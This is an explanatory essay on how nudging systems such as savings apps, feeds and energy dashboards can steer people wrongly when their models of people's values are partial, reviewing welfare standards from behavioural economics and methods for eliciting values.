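# Value misspecification in nudging systems: how partial models of people's values cause harm, and how to prevent it

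## What a nudging system is and how its picture of a person's values can be wrong

Nudging means steering people's choices by changing how their options appear, without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. An employer nudges by enrolling new staff in a pension plan unless they object, and a canteen nudges by putting fruit at eye level. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in *Nudge* (2008). They added that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid, so a ban on junk food does not count.

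A nudging system is software or an institution that selects and delivers nudges, often adapting them to each person. Examples include social media feeds, route planners, fitness apps and workplace pension schemes. Each works from a picture of what is good for the person, and that picture is always partial. A pension scheme may have a worker's age and salary but no information about the worker's sick mother. When the picture omits or distorts something that matters, the system can efficiently steer people toward outcomes they don't want, even if its builders meant well.

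### Choice architecture

Thaler and Sunstein explain their idea through an imaginary director of school catering, who finds that rearranging the food without changing the menu can raise or lower consumption of many items by as much as 25 percent. She could arrange the food to make the pupils best off, at random, or for the highest profit. She could also try to match what the pupils would choose on their own, but this won't work because their choices depend on where the food is placed. Thaler and Sunstein call the arrangement in which people encounter their options *choice architecture*, and whoever is responsible for it a *choice architect*. They argue that no design is neutral, because the food has to be arranged in some way.

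In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025) argues that this proves less than it seems to. He points out that many ways of framing the same choice give roughly the same results. He adds that old cities grew up without a planner, so an arrangement can exist without anybody having designed it. His objection is reasonable for wording, but weaker for software, where some post must come at the top of the feed and some number must go in the box, and very weak for defaults. A *default* is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, expect large numbers of people to end up with the default "whether or not it is good for them", and Koralus himself observes that some employees stay in a default pension plan because they never look at the paperwork.

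So it matters a good deal whether the default is good for them. Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges that make people better off "as judged by themselves". Philosophers and economists dispute what that standard means, but under any interpretation the architect needs to know something about the people in the queue.

### Nudges that adapt

The catering director arranges the food once for everyone, but software can rearrange it for each pupil on each visit. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word *hypernudge* for this kind of nudge. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. Neither compels the driver, but the hump slows an ambulance as much as any other vehicle, while Google Maps recalculates the route whenever the driver misses a turning or traffic builds up ahead. A hypernudge changes a person's choices in real time, using a growing profile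 of that person and trends across all users. It also sends data back to the choice architect, who can use them for other purposes. A hump affects a car or two at a time, whereas one algorithmic nudge by Facebook can reach millions of people at once.

*Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge* (Mills, 2022) defines a hypernudge more narrowly, as a system of nudges that change over time and in response to feedback. Personalisation alone is not enough. His counterexample is an American programme that texted high school students about their applications for financial aid. The texts prompted some students to begin, others to finish, and those who had finished to check their supporting documents. These messages were personal, but a short script sent them at fixed intervals.

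Machine learning also changes who designs nudges. Mills and Sætra (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, describe a choice architect as selecting, from a set of possible designs, the one most likely to serve a pre-set objective. Software can make that selection. According to *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (2023), a system that keeps learning from its users may start to nudge them without anyone having planned it. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can now write nudges too. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) proposes moving people towards greener options through the explanations that accompany recommendations. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, sees promise in AI "choice engines" that would make up for people's missing information and behavioural biases while leaving the decision to them.

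### The four parts of a nudging system

A nudging system has four parts, whether or not its builders drew them as separate boxes. The *value model* represents what matters to the person. The *response model* predicts what the person will do after each possible nudge. A *selection rule* combines these two models and picks a nudge, or decides against nudging. *Feedback* brings back a record of what happened. If $x$ is what the system has on file about a person, a typical selection rule picks the nudge $n$ that maximises

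$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid n, x)\, V(o, x)$$

where $P$, the response model, gives the probability of each outcome $o$ after that nudge, and $V$, the value model, gives the worth of that outcome to this person. Feedback mostly improves $P$. Software can observe whether people click, and so it gets better at predicting clicks. It cannot observe whether they were right to.

*Personalized nudging* (Mills, 2020) makes a similar distinction from the designer's side, between choice personalisation, which adapts the option the system nudges each person towards, and delivery personalisation, which adapts how it nudges them. A system can tailor its delivery to each person in fine detail and still nudge everyone towards the same option.

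As a hypothetical example, an ordinary savings app sets a default monthly contribution when a user signs up. The money moves from the user's bank account to a retirement fund on payday. The user can change the amount or stop paying with a few taps, so the default is a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense. The app also occasionally sends prompts, such as a reminder after a pay rise or a chart of projected income at seventy. Its value model contains only the user's wish for an adequate retirement income. Its response model uses age, pay and past behaviour to predict how high a default the user will leave unchanged and which prompts will lead the user to raise the contribution. The selection rule picks the combination of default and prompts expected to yield the most retirement income. The feedback is whether contributions rose, stayed the same or stopped.

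The designers mean well, and their users do want a pension. But users also need ready cash for a broken boiler or a month without work, and money in the retirement fund is hard to get out early. The app doesn't represent that need. A user with no emergency savings who never opens the settings looks the same in its data as a user whom the default suits.

### Systems without an explicit value model

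The makers of the savings app wrote a value down. Other systems have only a target, such as clicks or sales, and that target is their value model, even though many of their builders would say they have none. Software that ranks posts by predicted clicks treats the post with more predicted clicks as better for the user, whether or not anyone at the company believes it is. In Yeung's example, Google Maps lets the driver choose the destination but applies a value its makers chose, which is getting there fast.

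In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) doubt that designers can avoid defining what is good by aiming only to prevent harm. They study the software that picks posts, songs or products for people, and they take values to be whatever a person or group considers important in life. They note that a rule against false stories doesn't determine which true stories a news recommender should show. The recommender still has to rank those stories, and whatever it ranks them by amounts to a definition of good. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) describes how companies build such a definition deliberately, by naming an outcome, turning it into a metric and using the metric to adjust the recommendations. A company that starts from a convenient metric skips the first step, but its ranking still reflects a judgement about what is good.

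A system can model a person in great detail and still leave out their values. Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning*, built a household energy dashboard that records clicks, hesitation and, through face-reading software, the user's expression. A language model classifies the user by style of thinking (intuitive or analytical), attention, and progress towards changing behaviour. It then picks one of 23 nudging strategies and writes the message. All of this belongs to the response model. The designers set the goal of saving energy, and no component represents what warmth, convenience or money mean to the household.

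The dashboard's scale for progress runs from "pre-contemplation", meaning that the person is unaware of the issue, to maintaining the new habit. Someone who has thought about the tumble dryer and decided to keep using it has no place on that scale, except perhaps as a beginner. The dashboard put 6 of its 15 test users in the lowest stage. Users can give a nudge a thumbs down, but the system uses that rating to choose its strategy, so when a user objects to the goal, the system tries another way to reach the same goal. None of this shows that the dashboard hurt anyone. Its users rated the nudges 4.73 out of 5 for being helpful and appropriate, though in single sessions of 20 to 30 minutes and with no comparison group.

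### Five forms of value misspecification

*Value misspecification* is a mismatch between the value model and what matters to the person. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a sharper definition for the rewards used to train AI systems, calling a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks outcomes. For a nudging system, this means that the value model ranks some pair of outcomes in the opposite order from the person's own values. With the savings app, the pair might be a larger pension with an overdraft and a smaller pension without one. The true objective in machine-learning research is what the developers want, but for nudging it is what matters to the person, so a system can do exactly what its developers intended and still be misspecified.

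*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts such errors into wrong weights, wrong measures of a concept, and measures that cover too narrow a domain. Its simulations each had a single, fixed true objective. Nudging systems serve many people over many years, so they can go wrong in other ways too. In practice, it is also useful to separate a value that the designers measured badly from one that they never included. This gives five forms of error.

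The savings app as it stands has *a value left out*, ready cash. Pan and colleagues found a comparable case in a simulated epidemic, where their program balanced public health against the economic burden of restrictions but ignored the political consequences. Larger versions of the program imposed restrictions early, while hospitals still showed few signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but such a policy might provoke unrest.

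A system has *a bad proxy* when it aims at the right value but measures it badly. Viewing time is easier to measure than satisfaction, and Pan and colleagues cite YouTube as a service where too much emphasis on watch time harmed user satisfaction. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that behavioural proxies err in a consistent direction. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and easier to predict, so a system that learns from behaviour learns mostly about those reactions. The savings app would have a bad proxy if its designers measured contentment by counting the users who leave the default alone, because the count would include people who left it alone out of inertia.

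A model with *wrong weights* includes everything that matters but gives some values too much or too little importance. Pan and colleagues give the example of a traffic system that should reduce both commuting time and acceleration, which adds to carbon emissions, but penalises acceleration too little. An improved savings app might include ready cash but treat it as a minor convenience, when a user who lives from one payday to the next would put it first. Reviewers can easily miss this error, because if they check the model against a list of values, they will find every one.

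Weights that suit one user may be wrong for another, which leads to the error of *one person's values applied to another*. *The Future of Nudging Will Be Personal*, an article in the magazine Behavioral Scientist, describes a nudge that also made "tightwads" spend less, moving them further from what was best for them. One nudge for everybody can raise average welfare while badly harming some people, which Mills, borrowing a phrase from Sunstein, calls the problem of heterogeneity. More effective prompts make this harm worse. If the savings app bases its idea of a sensible contribution on salaried users and then learns which prompt works on each freelancer, the freelancers will run short of cash sooner.

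Finally, a value model can be *out of date*. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz mention automatic renewal, which keeps many people subscribed for a long time to magazines they do not read. Each subscription presumably reflected what the person wanted at first. A savings app that asked about a user's plans at twenty-five and never asked again would make the same mistake if the user now had a child to feed. It is harder to tell when a model went out of date if the system helped change the person's values, and Lerman warns that exposure to algorithms may do this.

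### Nudges that fail and dark patterns

A misspecified value model does not always cause harm. Pan and colleagues tested nine deliberately flawed objectives, and performance on the true objective fell in five of them. In a nudging system, the harm depends largely on whether people follow the nudge. Mills and Sætra call the share of people who choose the encouraged option its *potency*. They cite opt-out organ donation as a highly potent default, since around 98 to 99 percent of people in several European countries count as donors. Potency does not measure whether the option suits the people who end up with it. If users of the savings app all ignore its default and its prompts, the designers' neglect of ready cash harms nobody. If the designers then improve the response model but not the value model, more users will follow the nudges and their current accounts will start to empty.

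A value error and a failed nudge therefore call for opposite reactions, and a team that looks only at uptake cannot tell which one is needed. The literature review by Santilli and colleagues lists a nudge's effectiveness, or how well it achieves the intended behaviour, separately from its effect on the user's goals, preferences or well-being. A team that reports only effectiveness will record a harmful default as a success.

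A *dark pattern* is an interface design that deceives or manipulates people into choices they would not otherwise make. UChicago News gives the example of a newspaper that lets readers subscribe with one click but makes them call during limited hours to cancel. Thaler and Sunstein call such friction "sludge". The publisher presumably knows that these readers want to cancel, so the design does not result from a mistake about their values. A fair test for such a mistake is whether the designers would want to change the design if they learned what their users really care about, as the makers of the savings app would.

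The test is harder to apply when nobody chose the design. A learning system optimized for renewals might end up hiding the cancel button because that raises them, and its owners might never check. Lerman would class this as *functional misalignment*, in which a system works as designed but relies on signals that diverge from what people value. Whether the cause is malice or neglect makes little difference to a reader looking for the button, but it does affect the remedy. Better information about users' values would help the makers of the savings app repair it, while a publisher determined to keep its subscribers could use the same information to hold on to them longer.

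## Deciding what counts as good for the person being nudged

The savings app's designers need a standard to compare its value model with before they can call the model wrong. A user might keep the default contribution for three years, pay overdraft fees every winter, and still say she is glad of the pension. A financial adviser would have told her to build up some cash first, and she might have agreed if she had seen the figures when she signed up. Whether the app served her well depends on whether we judge by her view today, the adviser's view, or the view she would have reached with better information. Each of these standards has defenders, while other writers would look only at what she chooses, or only at how free she is to choose.

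### The person's own judgement

Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" criterion works best when a nudge helps a person get something they already want. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) compares such nudges to satellite navigation, which leaves the destination to the driver. It describes Luke, who has heart disease and forgets his pills until his doctor starts texting him. Edna, a professor, had long meant to join her university's pension plan and is glad when the university enrols her automatically. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and gruesome pictures on the packet make him quit. All three wanted the result beforehand and approve of it afterwards, so their judgement is the same whether they are asked before or after the nudge.

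To gauge how many people resemble Ted, Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small, and 70 percent said they did. The economist Sugden (2017), in a reply with the same title, *Better off, as judged by themselves*, objects that the question sets a very low bar. The question also opens with "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. Sugden would rather count the people who use tools for restraining themselves. He cites a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, where about 3,000 accounts a week were locked after their owners pressed a "panic button". That is roughly one user in 900 each week, though many of the others presumably had no need to restrain themselves. Neither figure shows how many users of a savings app want help with saving.

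Judging a nudge by whether the person thinks it left them better off is ambiguous when the nudge changes their mind. In one of Sunstein's examples, Jonathan enjoys phoning friends while he drives until vivid warnings put him off, and now he cannot imagine why anyone does it. The warnings made him better off by his later judgement but not by his earlier one. Other people have no earlier judgement, and the nudge shapes the preference they form. Mary prefers whichever health plan she gets by default, whether it is a cheap Bronze plan with thin cover or an expensive Gold plan with generous cover. Thomas, who is seriously ill, accepts an operation if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and declines if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it.

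Sunstein concedes that his standard does not settle Mary's case or Thomas's. He argues that it still excludes nudges that people regret. In other cases, he would inquire directly into people's welfare or look at what informed people select when they choose actively. Sugden thinks the problem is more serious, because Thomas's judgement depends on how the doctor frames the decision and so cannot determine which frame the doctor should use. That judgement could also change if Thomas read a website with the opposite emphasis shortly before the operation. A satisfaction survey has the same weakness. If users of the savings app would be equally content contributing 4 or 8 percent, their contentment is no evidence for either rate.

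### Reflective preferences and the inner rational agent

One approach is to judge what is good for people by the choices they would make on reflection, rather than the choices they actually make. Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Economists and philosophers use the term *preference purification* for the attempt to remove such errors. It is attractive because it respects people's own aims while correcting their mistakes. Some mistakes are easy to identify. The philosopher Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, gives the example of Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. She wanted wine but not poison, so we can call her choice a mistake without a theory of her deeper self.

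Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept some cases of this kind. Households often pay more than they need to for exactly the same energy, and it is reasonable to call that a mistake, because the prices rank the tariffs whatever the household thinks. Their objection concerns choices without an outside ranking, such as cake or fruit. It runs like this:

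1. A nudge works only if the person's choice depends on how the options appear.
2. The choices alone therefore cannot show which presentation is best. The choice architect needs the preference behind them, the one the person would reveal if free of error.
3. That hidden preference must not vary with the presentation too, or the architect is back where she started.
4. It must also be the person's own judgement. If it were simply a fact about health or money, the architect could consult the fact directly, and "as judged by themselves" would do no work.
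5. So each person must have some way of reasoning that, without errors, would produce a stable ranking of the options.

Infante and colleagues call whatever does this reasoning an *inner rational agent*, trapped inside a psychological shell that misinforms it and weakens its will. They find that the work they review doesn't explain how this agent reasons. Economists describe in detail the psychology that makes people's choices inconsistent, but assume that the agent underneath would choose consistently.

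To test the assumption, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, an ordinary man called Joe who has been given Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. When Joe chooses between cake and fruit, he takes whichever is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner knows everything about how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he has Joe's feelings, so he is also drawn to whichever is in front. If his knowledge doesn't settle which is better overall, he can follow that inclination without making any error of reasoning, and his choice will vary with the display.

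A defender of purification might identify the inner agent with what psychologists call System 2, the slow, reflective side of thinking, rather than the fast, automatic System 1. Infante and colleagues answer that System 2 evolved later and seems mainly to help when System 1 runs into difficulty, so there is little reason to expect it to hold a full set of consistent preferences. A defender might instead insist that a truly rational person ranks every pair of options. But SuperReasoner would then have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, so the ranking would not be one Joe had all along.

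*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification differently, arguing that it needs only *structural* rationality (roughly, coherence among a person's attitudes) and no inner agent. Coherence constrains those attitudes, but it doesn't determine how to resolve a conflict between them. Infante and colleagues cite an experiment in which students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had one wanted $7.12 to give it up. The difference in framing hardly justifies doubling the price, but coherence alone doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

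The objection doesn't apply to Edna, who had a settled wish to join the plan. But it does refute the assumption that people must have a true preference whenever their choices depend on how the options are presented, and those are the choices that nudges can change.

Infante and colleagues accept a more modest use of the same techniques, which they call *regularisation*. For example, a physician choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. She may fit a consistent model to those answers, because she must decide somehow, but she should not claim to have discovered what the patient really preferred. Builders of value models are often in her position. If they mistake their model for a user's true preferences, they will be tempted to treat the user's objections as further errors on the user's part.

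### Choices that hold however the options appear

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, give up the search for true preferences and work with choices alone. They separate the set of options, $X$, from the *ancillary conditions*, $d$. These are features such as timing or a default that may change what the person picks but that a planner treats as irrelevant to the person's welfare. Let $C(X,d)$ be the options the person is willing to choose, and let $G$ be the set of situations from which the planner takes guidance. Then $x$ is *unambiguously chosen over* $y$, written $x\,P^{*}\,y$, if

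$$y \notin C(X,d) \quad \text{for every } (X,d) \in G \text{ with } x, y \in X.$$

This means that the person never picks $y$ when $x$ is available, however the options appear. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this relation has no cycles, and that any other relation that never contradicts a choice in $G$ draws fewer distinctions. Where choices conflict, their relation gives only a partial answer. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, considers someone who would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on the framing. The analyst concludes only that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to that person.

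This caution makes nudges hard to justify. Suppose a user keeps whichever contribution rate is the default, 4 percent or 8 percent. She chooses each rate when the other is available, so neither ranks above the other and changing the default cannot count as an improvement. The same problem arises with any nudge that changes a person's choice, so the standard can endorse such a nudge only if the planner first excludes some choices from $G$. Bernheim and Rangel want planners to state and justify these exclusions.

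Bernheim would exclude choices that rest on a misunderstanding of how options lead to outcomes, such as when a user keeps the 8 percent default because she wrongly thinks she can withdraw the money next month. But if she knows the terms and does not bother to change the default, her choice still counts and the conflict between her choices remains. The standard is also hard to apply in practice because it compares one person's choices under different presentations, and companies mostly see different people under each, like the two groups of students with the mugs.

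### Expert views and Hausman's generalisations

Experts can rank outcomes even where a person's choices conflict. The best argument for letting them do so is that people sometimes pursue ends that make their lives go badly. *Behavioral welfare economics* starts by deferring to people's choices but says that deference should give way when those choices make people worse off. It gives the example of people whose choices lead to early death or serious illness without nearly enough benefit in return. Bernheim objects that if someone understands what it is like to eat apples and pears and prefers apples, an analyst who would weigh the experience differently has a different opinion but no objective ground for imposing it. He also does not think happiness surveys settle the matter. In his example, a party guest says she would be happier with wine but takes a soft drink because she has to drive home.

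Hausman's approach requires less of the experts. In 2016 he disputed that Thaler and Sunstein needed an inner agent, but he now accepts the objection to it and abandons "as judged by themselves" as the test of a successful nudge. He relies instead on generalisations about what benefits most people. For a canteen, three are enough: fruit is a healthier dessert than chocolate mousse, better health is good, and mousse has no other generally important benefit. The canteen's owner cannot know whether fruit is better for any particular customer, but she has good reason to put it in front because many customers will probably benefit and anyone who wants mousse can easily take it.

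The third generalisation is the weak one, because pleasure seems to be a fairly general benefit of chocolate mousse. For the savings app, the equivalent claim is that money has no generally important use before retirement, which is false for anyone who needs to replace a broken boiler. Hausman's method is useful because it makes such claims explicit, so people can dispute them.

His defence is weaker when a system aims its nudges at individuals. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, a higher default benefits 80 of them by $100 each and costs the other 20 $500 each unless they opt out. If 10 of those 20 opt out, the group gains $3,000. If the app learns to time and word its prompts so well that only 2 of the 20 opt out, while the other 80 behave as before, the group loses $1,000. The higher default still suits most users, consistent with the generalisation, but the better prompts have removed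 most of the protection that easy opt-outs gave the exceptions.

Personal data also make it harder for designers to plead ignorance of what is good for a particular person. Hausman says that policymakers cannot know whether one person, Nancy, would be better off saving for retirement. But an app connected to her bank account may record three overdrafts since June. Its designers could then use a narrower generalisation, about people with overdrafts and no savings, and give her a lower default contribution. Hausman's argument still holds when a system tailors the default in this way, which Mills calls choice personalisation, but it fails when the system personalises only how it delivers the nudge.

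Even the narrower generalisation can miss what matters to Nancy, who may be overdrawn because she is paying for a course she has wanted to take for years. Hausman also assumes that whoever designs the nudge has the authority to promote people's well-being, while granting that others may contest this. A public health department can cite its mandate, but an app's maker has at most the users' agreement.

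### Opportunity in place of welfare

Sugden thinks the choice architect should not judge people's welfare at all. *The opportunity criterion* (2004) assesses economic systems by the opportunities they give people, whether or not those people have coherent preferences. *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* puts opportunity before welfare and before particular ingredients of well-being, such as health. This view is appealing because people who know that their choices vary with context may still want others to respect those choices. It also means that nobody has to work out which of Mary's two health plans she really prefers, as long as she can have either.

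A hidden cancel button clearly fails the standard because it makes an option harder to reach. The standard is less helpful with defaults. If users can change a default contribution of 4 or 8 percent with the same few taps, they have the same opportunities under both, so the standard favours neither. Over a lifetime, their opportunities do differ, because a larger contribution gives the user more to spend at seventy and less this winter. But neither set of opportunities contains the other, and Crettez (2023), in *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets*, finds Sugden's approach hard to apply to such comparisons. *Taking psychology seriously* calls the approach a step in the right direction that still takes too little from psychology.

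### Questions the person has not settled

SuperReasoner's indecision about cake hardly matters, but people can be undecided in the same way about their whole lives. In *Nudges and hard choices*, Raskoff (2022) calls a choice hard when a person prefers one option in some respects and the other in others, and has no settled rate for trading these off. Such a person has *incomplete preferences*, meaning she neither prefers one option overall nor regards the two as exactly equal.

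Slightly improving one option can reveal whether someone considers two options equally good or has incomplete preferences between them. Raskoff discusses someone torn between law and philosophy. If she thought the two careers exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make her prefer law. If the extra money doesn't settle the choice, her preferences are probably incomplete. The test isn't conclusive, because the money might also fail to settle the choice for someone who does prefer one career but hasn't yet worked out which. Raskoff answers that for some people the choice remains difficult even after careful thought and with all the relevant facts.

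Suppose a careers website shows this student more stories about young barristers because she responds to them. Raskoff thinks such a nudge could go wrong in two ways. The student may *drift* into law because it is the easiest path, without ever deciding that it suits her. Or she may *adapt*, and come to prefer law because she has ended up in it. Either way, she loses the chance to decide for herself how to weigh her values, which Raskoff calls *formative autonomy*. The loss is small when a restaurant steers an undecided customer from pancakes to oatmeal, but serious when the choice is between further chemotherapy and hospice care. Raskoff admits that she can't yet explain how anyone settles such a question rationally. People also drift into law because of their parents, but a student can argue with her parents, whereas she may never learn that the website favoured law.

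The website's mistake is to supply a ranking of law and philosophy when the student has none. A value model that gives each outcome a single number cannot avoid this. If the builders give law and philosophy equal scores to represent her indecision, a 1 percent rise in lawyers' pay puts law ahead, and the system recommends law even though she is as undecided as before. The builders need a way to record "not settled" that differs from a tie.

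There are still limits on how a system may nudge someone who has no prior value for it to get right. The student may be sure that she prefers both law and philosophy to accountancy, and a model can be wrong about that. If the system nudges her towards one of the two, her later satisfaction doesn't justify the nudge if she would have been equally satisfied with the other. Worse, the system may have produced that satisfaction itself.

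### An unavoidable arrangement need not be an optimised one

Thaler and Sunstein would reply that somebody has to arrange the options anyway. Koralus sets out what an employer can do with a pension: enrol staff unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or require an *active choice*, which asks each person to choose and sets no default. Active choice takes everyone's time and attention, and the order or wording of the question may still favour one answer. An employer who offers a plan has to do one of these things, and each will affect who joins.

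That much is right, so designers are still responsible if they leave things as they were. Not enrolling people in a pension is also a default, and it was the wrong one for Edna. But the argument shows only that some arrangement must exist, not that designers should search for the one with the greatest effect, let alone repeat the search for each user. The careers website has to list law somewhere. It could list careers alphabetically, shuffle them on every visit, or let students sort them by salary or length of training. Whatever comes first will probably get more attention, so none of these designs is perfectly neutral, but none involves learning which story will make a particular student click on law. To justify doing that, the designers need evidence that the student wants to become a lawyer.

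### What the designer should write down

No standard covers every case, so a team should record which one it is using for each nudge. "We act in users' interests" is too vague to find fault with. To make the record useful, the team should specify whose judgement counts, when and with what information it is made, and what evidence would show that the nudge had failed.

The designers of the savings app might decide that each user should judge how to balance cash now against income later. A new user may not have made that judgement yet, so the designers have to base the initial default on a generalisation about users. They should record that the generalisation is their own and which group it describes, such as salaried employees with three months' expenses in the bank. Users outside that group need a different default or a prompt to choose for themselves.

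The date of the user's answer matters because people change their minds, sometimes because of the app. The designers could ask the user at sign-up and again after a year, and say in advance which answer they will follow if the two differ. The information she is given should include how much money she will have left each month after bills and how hard it is to withdraw money early. If she approved the contribution without knowing these things, she lacked relevant facts, as Gertrude did, though with less at stake.

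Evidence that the default has failed must be something the team could observe, such as a rise in overdrafts among users who kept it, or a finding that similar users who saw the full figures and chose actively mostly picked a much lower contribution. Low uptake would show only that the nudge was weak, and high satisfaction proves little if users would have been just as satisfied with another default. The team should set the thresholds before launch, for example by agreeing to lower the default if more than one user in twenty goes overdrawn within three months of a rise in contributions.

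## Finding out what people value

The designers of the savings app have decided that each user should judge how to balance cash now against income later. They still have to find out each user's judgement, which many users have never put into words. *Elicitation* is any procedure for finding out what people value. The designers could ask users directly, have them choose between plans, read what they have written or watch what they do. Each procedure tends to produce its own kind of error, and a team that knows which error to expect can check for it.

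### Value questionnaires

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values that he finds across cultures: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature. In *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), he arranges them in a circle. Neighbours such as conformity and tradition tend to go together, while opposite values such as security and stimulation tend to conflict. In one of his questionnaires, people read short descriptions of imaginary individuals and rate on a six-point scale how much each resembles them.

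Some people rate everything highly, so researchers subtract each person's average from their ratings. If one user rates security 5 and averages 4.5 over all ten values, her score for security is +0.5. If another rates it 4 but averages 3, his score is +1. Relative to their other values, security matters more to him than to her, even though he gave it the lower rating.

A questionnaire takes minutes, and a company can send it to every user. But the values it measures are too general to guide some nudges. A pension gives security, but so does an emergency fund, so a high score for security doesn't show whether the savings app should raise or lower a user's contribution. A team can spot this problem when users with the same profile want opposite things. Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025), in *Why don't you do what you said you would?*, add that people asked directly about their values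 may give incomplete or hypothetical answers that don't match how they behave.

### Trade-off and pairwise-choice tasks

Instead of asking how much security matters, the designers could ask users to choose between concrete plans. One plan might leave a user $400 a month after bills and pay $900 a month at seventy. Another leaves $300 and pays $1,200. After a dozen or so such pairs, the designers can fit a model in which a plan that leaves $c$ dollars now and pays $r$ dollars at seventy is worth

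$$V = w_c\,c + w_r\,r$$

to the user, who picks plan A over plan B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}.$$

The ratio $w_c/w_r$ is the number of dollars of later income the user would give up for one dollar of present cash. Someone who reliably picks the $400 plan in this pair has a ratio above 3, because she gives up $300 a month at seventy to keep $100 a month now. Few other methods produce the weights that a selection rule needs.

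The method works best when the designers already know which features matter. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, had nine people each decide 50 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must stay on course or swerve, with different victims either way. The researchers trained a small neural network on 30 of each person's choices. It predicted a person's other choices with 79 percent accuracy when each dilemma was represented by 26 numbers. Accuracy fell to 67 percent when a network was given pictures of the same dilemmas instead.

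People can't express a value through their choices if the options don't differ on it. The savings plans above all let the user withdraw money equally quickly, so her choices can't show that she cares about this. A comment box under each pair is an easy way to catch such omissions. Forced choices can also produce a ranking that doesn't reflect the person's views. To guard against this, designers can offer "I can't decide" as an answer, repeat some pairs in different words, and use Raskoff's test of slightly improving one option.

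### Interviews and participatory workshops

Open conversation can reveal values that nobody thought to put on a list. *Value sensitive design*, an approach that the information scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed, makes such conversation part of designing technology. Designers work out who the system will affect and which values may be at stake, study those people through interviews, surveys and observation, and examine how technical features support or obstruct the values they find. They return to these tasks as the design changes. They also consider people who never use the system but live with its effects, such as the partner who shares a savings-app user's bills. Organisations that follow the technical standard IEEE 7000 also elicit values from the people a system affects.

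One interviewing technique is *laddering*, in which the interviewer keeps asking why. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a chain from a feature of the situation, through its consequences, to a value. A user of the savings app might say that she lowered her contribution to keep more money in her current account. She wants it there because her mother's care costs vary from month to month, and paying them matters to her because she promised to keep her mother out of a care home. With a questionnaire, the designers could have classified her motive as benevolence, but they would not have learned that the costs vary, which they need to know to set a sensible default.

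Interviews take hours of skilled work, so a team usually talks to only dozens of people, even though it designs for many more. For *Lived experience in dialogue*, Jansen, de Reuver and colleagues worked with 38 young people, parents and youth-care professionals on how well-being chatbots should model their users. A sample of that size is enough to find values that designers had overlooked, but not to estimate how common those values are. If a second group raises important concerns that the first never mentioned, the team stopped interviewing too early.

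People also adapt their requests to what they believe a system can do. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks a household robot for tea and gets it made from the stale leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. She wanted good leaves but didn't think to say so. Asking whether tea is all she wants won't help much, since her omission reflects what she assumes about the robot and the task. The robot can learn more if she proposes a plan, such as having it climb a ladder to fetch the better leaves. Even though it can't climb ladders, the plan shows what result she had in mind. Similarly, a user who believes that the savings app can see her bank balance has no reason to mention that she is short of cash. An interviewer can uncover this by asking her what she expects the app to do next month, and why.

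### Value lists drawn from what people write

A team that cannot interview many people may still have thousands of comments from them. *Axies* (2021), by Enrico Liscio and colleagues, is a method for turning such text into a list of values specific to one context. Annotators read opinions and list the values they see, with keywords for each. Language software chooses each new opinion to differ from those they have already read, so they don't have to read hundreds of near-duplicates. The annotators then meet to merge their lists. Liscio and colleagues tried the method on public opinions about Covid-19 measures and sustainable energy.

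For a savings app, such a list might contain "not depending on my children", which is far more useful to a designer than "security". But the list doesn't show how much each value matters or which users hold it, and it may leave out people who don't post comments. Making it mainly requires a few days' work from a small group of annotators.

The list also depends on how the annotators interpret the text. *CIVICS* (2024), a dataset for studying cultural values in language models, used five annotators to label statements with values. Some applied a label only if a matching keyword appeared, while others applied every label that could be relevant, so the group met and agreed on the broader rule. All five were White, aged 25 to 45 and based in the United States, Britain or the European Union, so their agreement doesn't show that readers elsewhere would see the same values.

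People often disagree about which value a text expresses, even when they share a theory and written definitions. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve people received a guide to Schwartz's ten values and picked the most prominent one in short Russian texts. Two people judged each of 1,000 texts and picked the same value for 62.4 percent of them. Many of the other texts probably express more than one value, in which case neither reader was wrong. A team can measure this disagreement by giving two annotators the same sample. Where they often disagree, the team should keep both labels instead of choosing one by majority vote.

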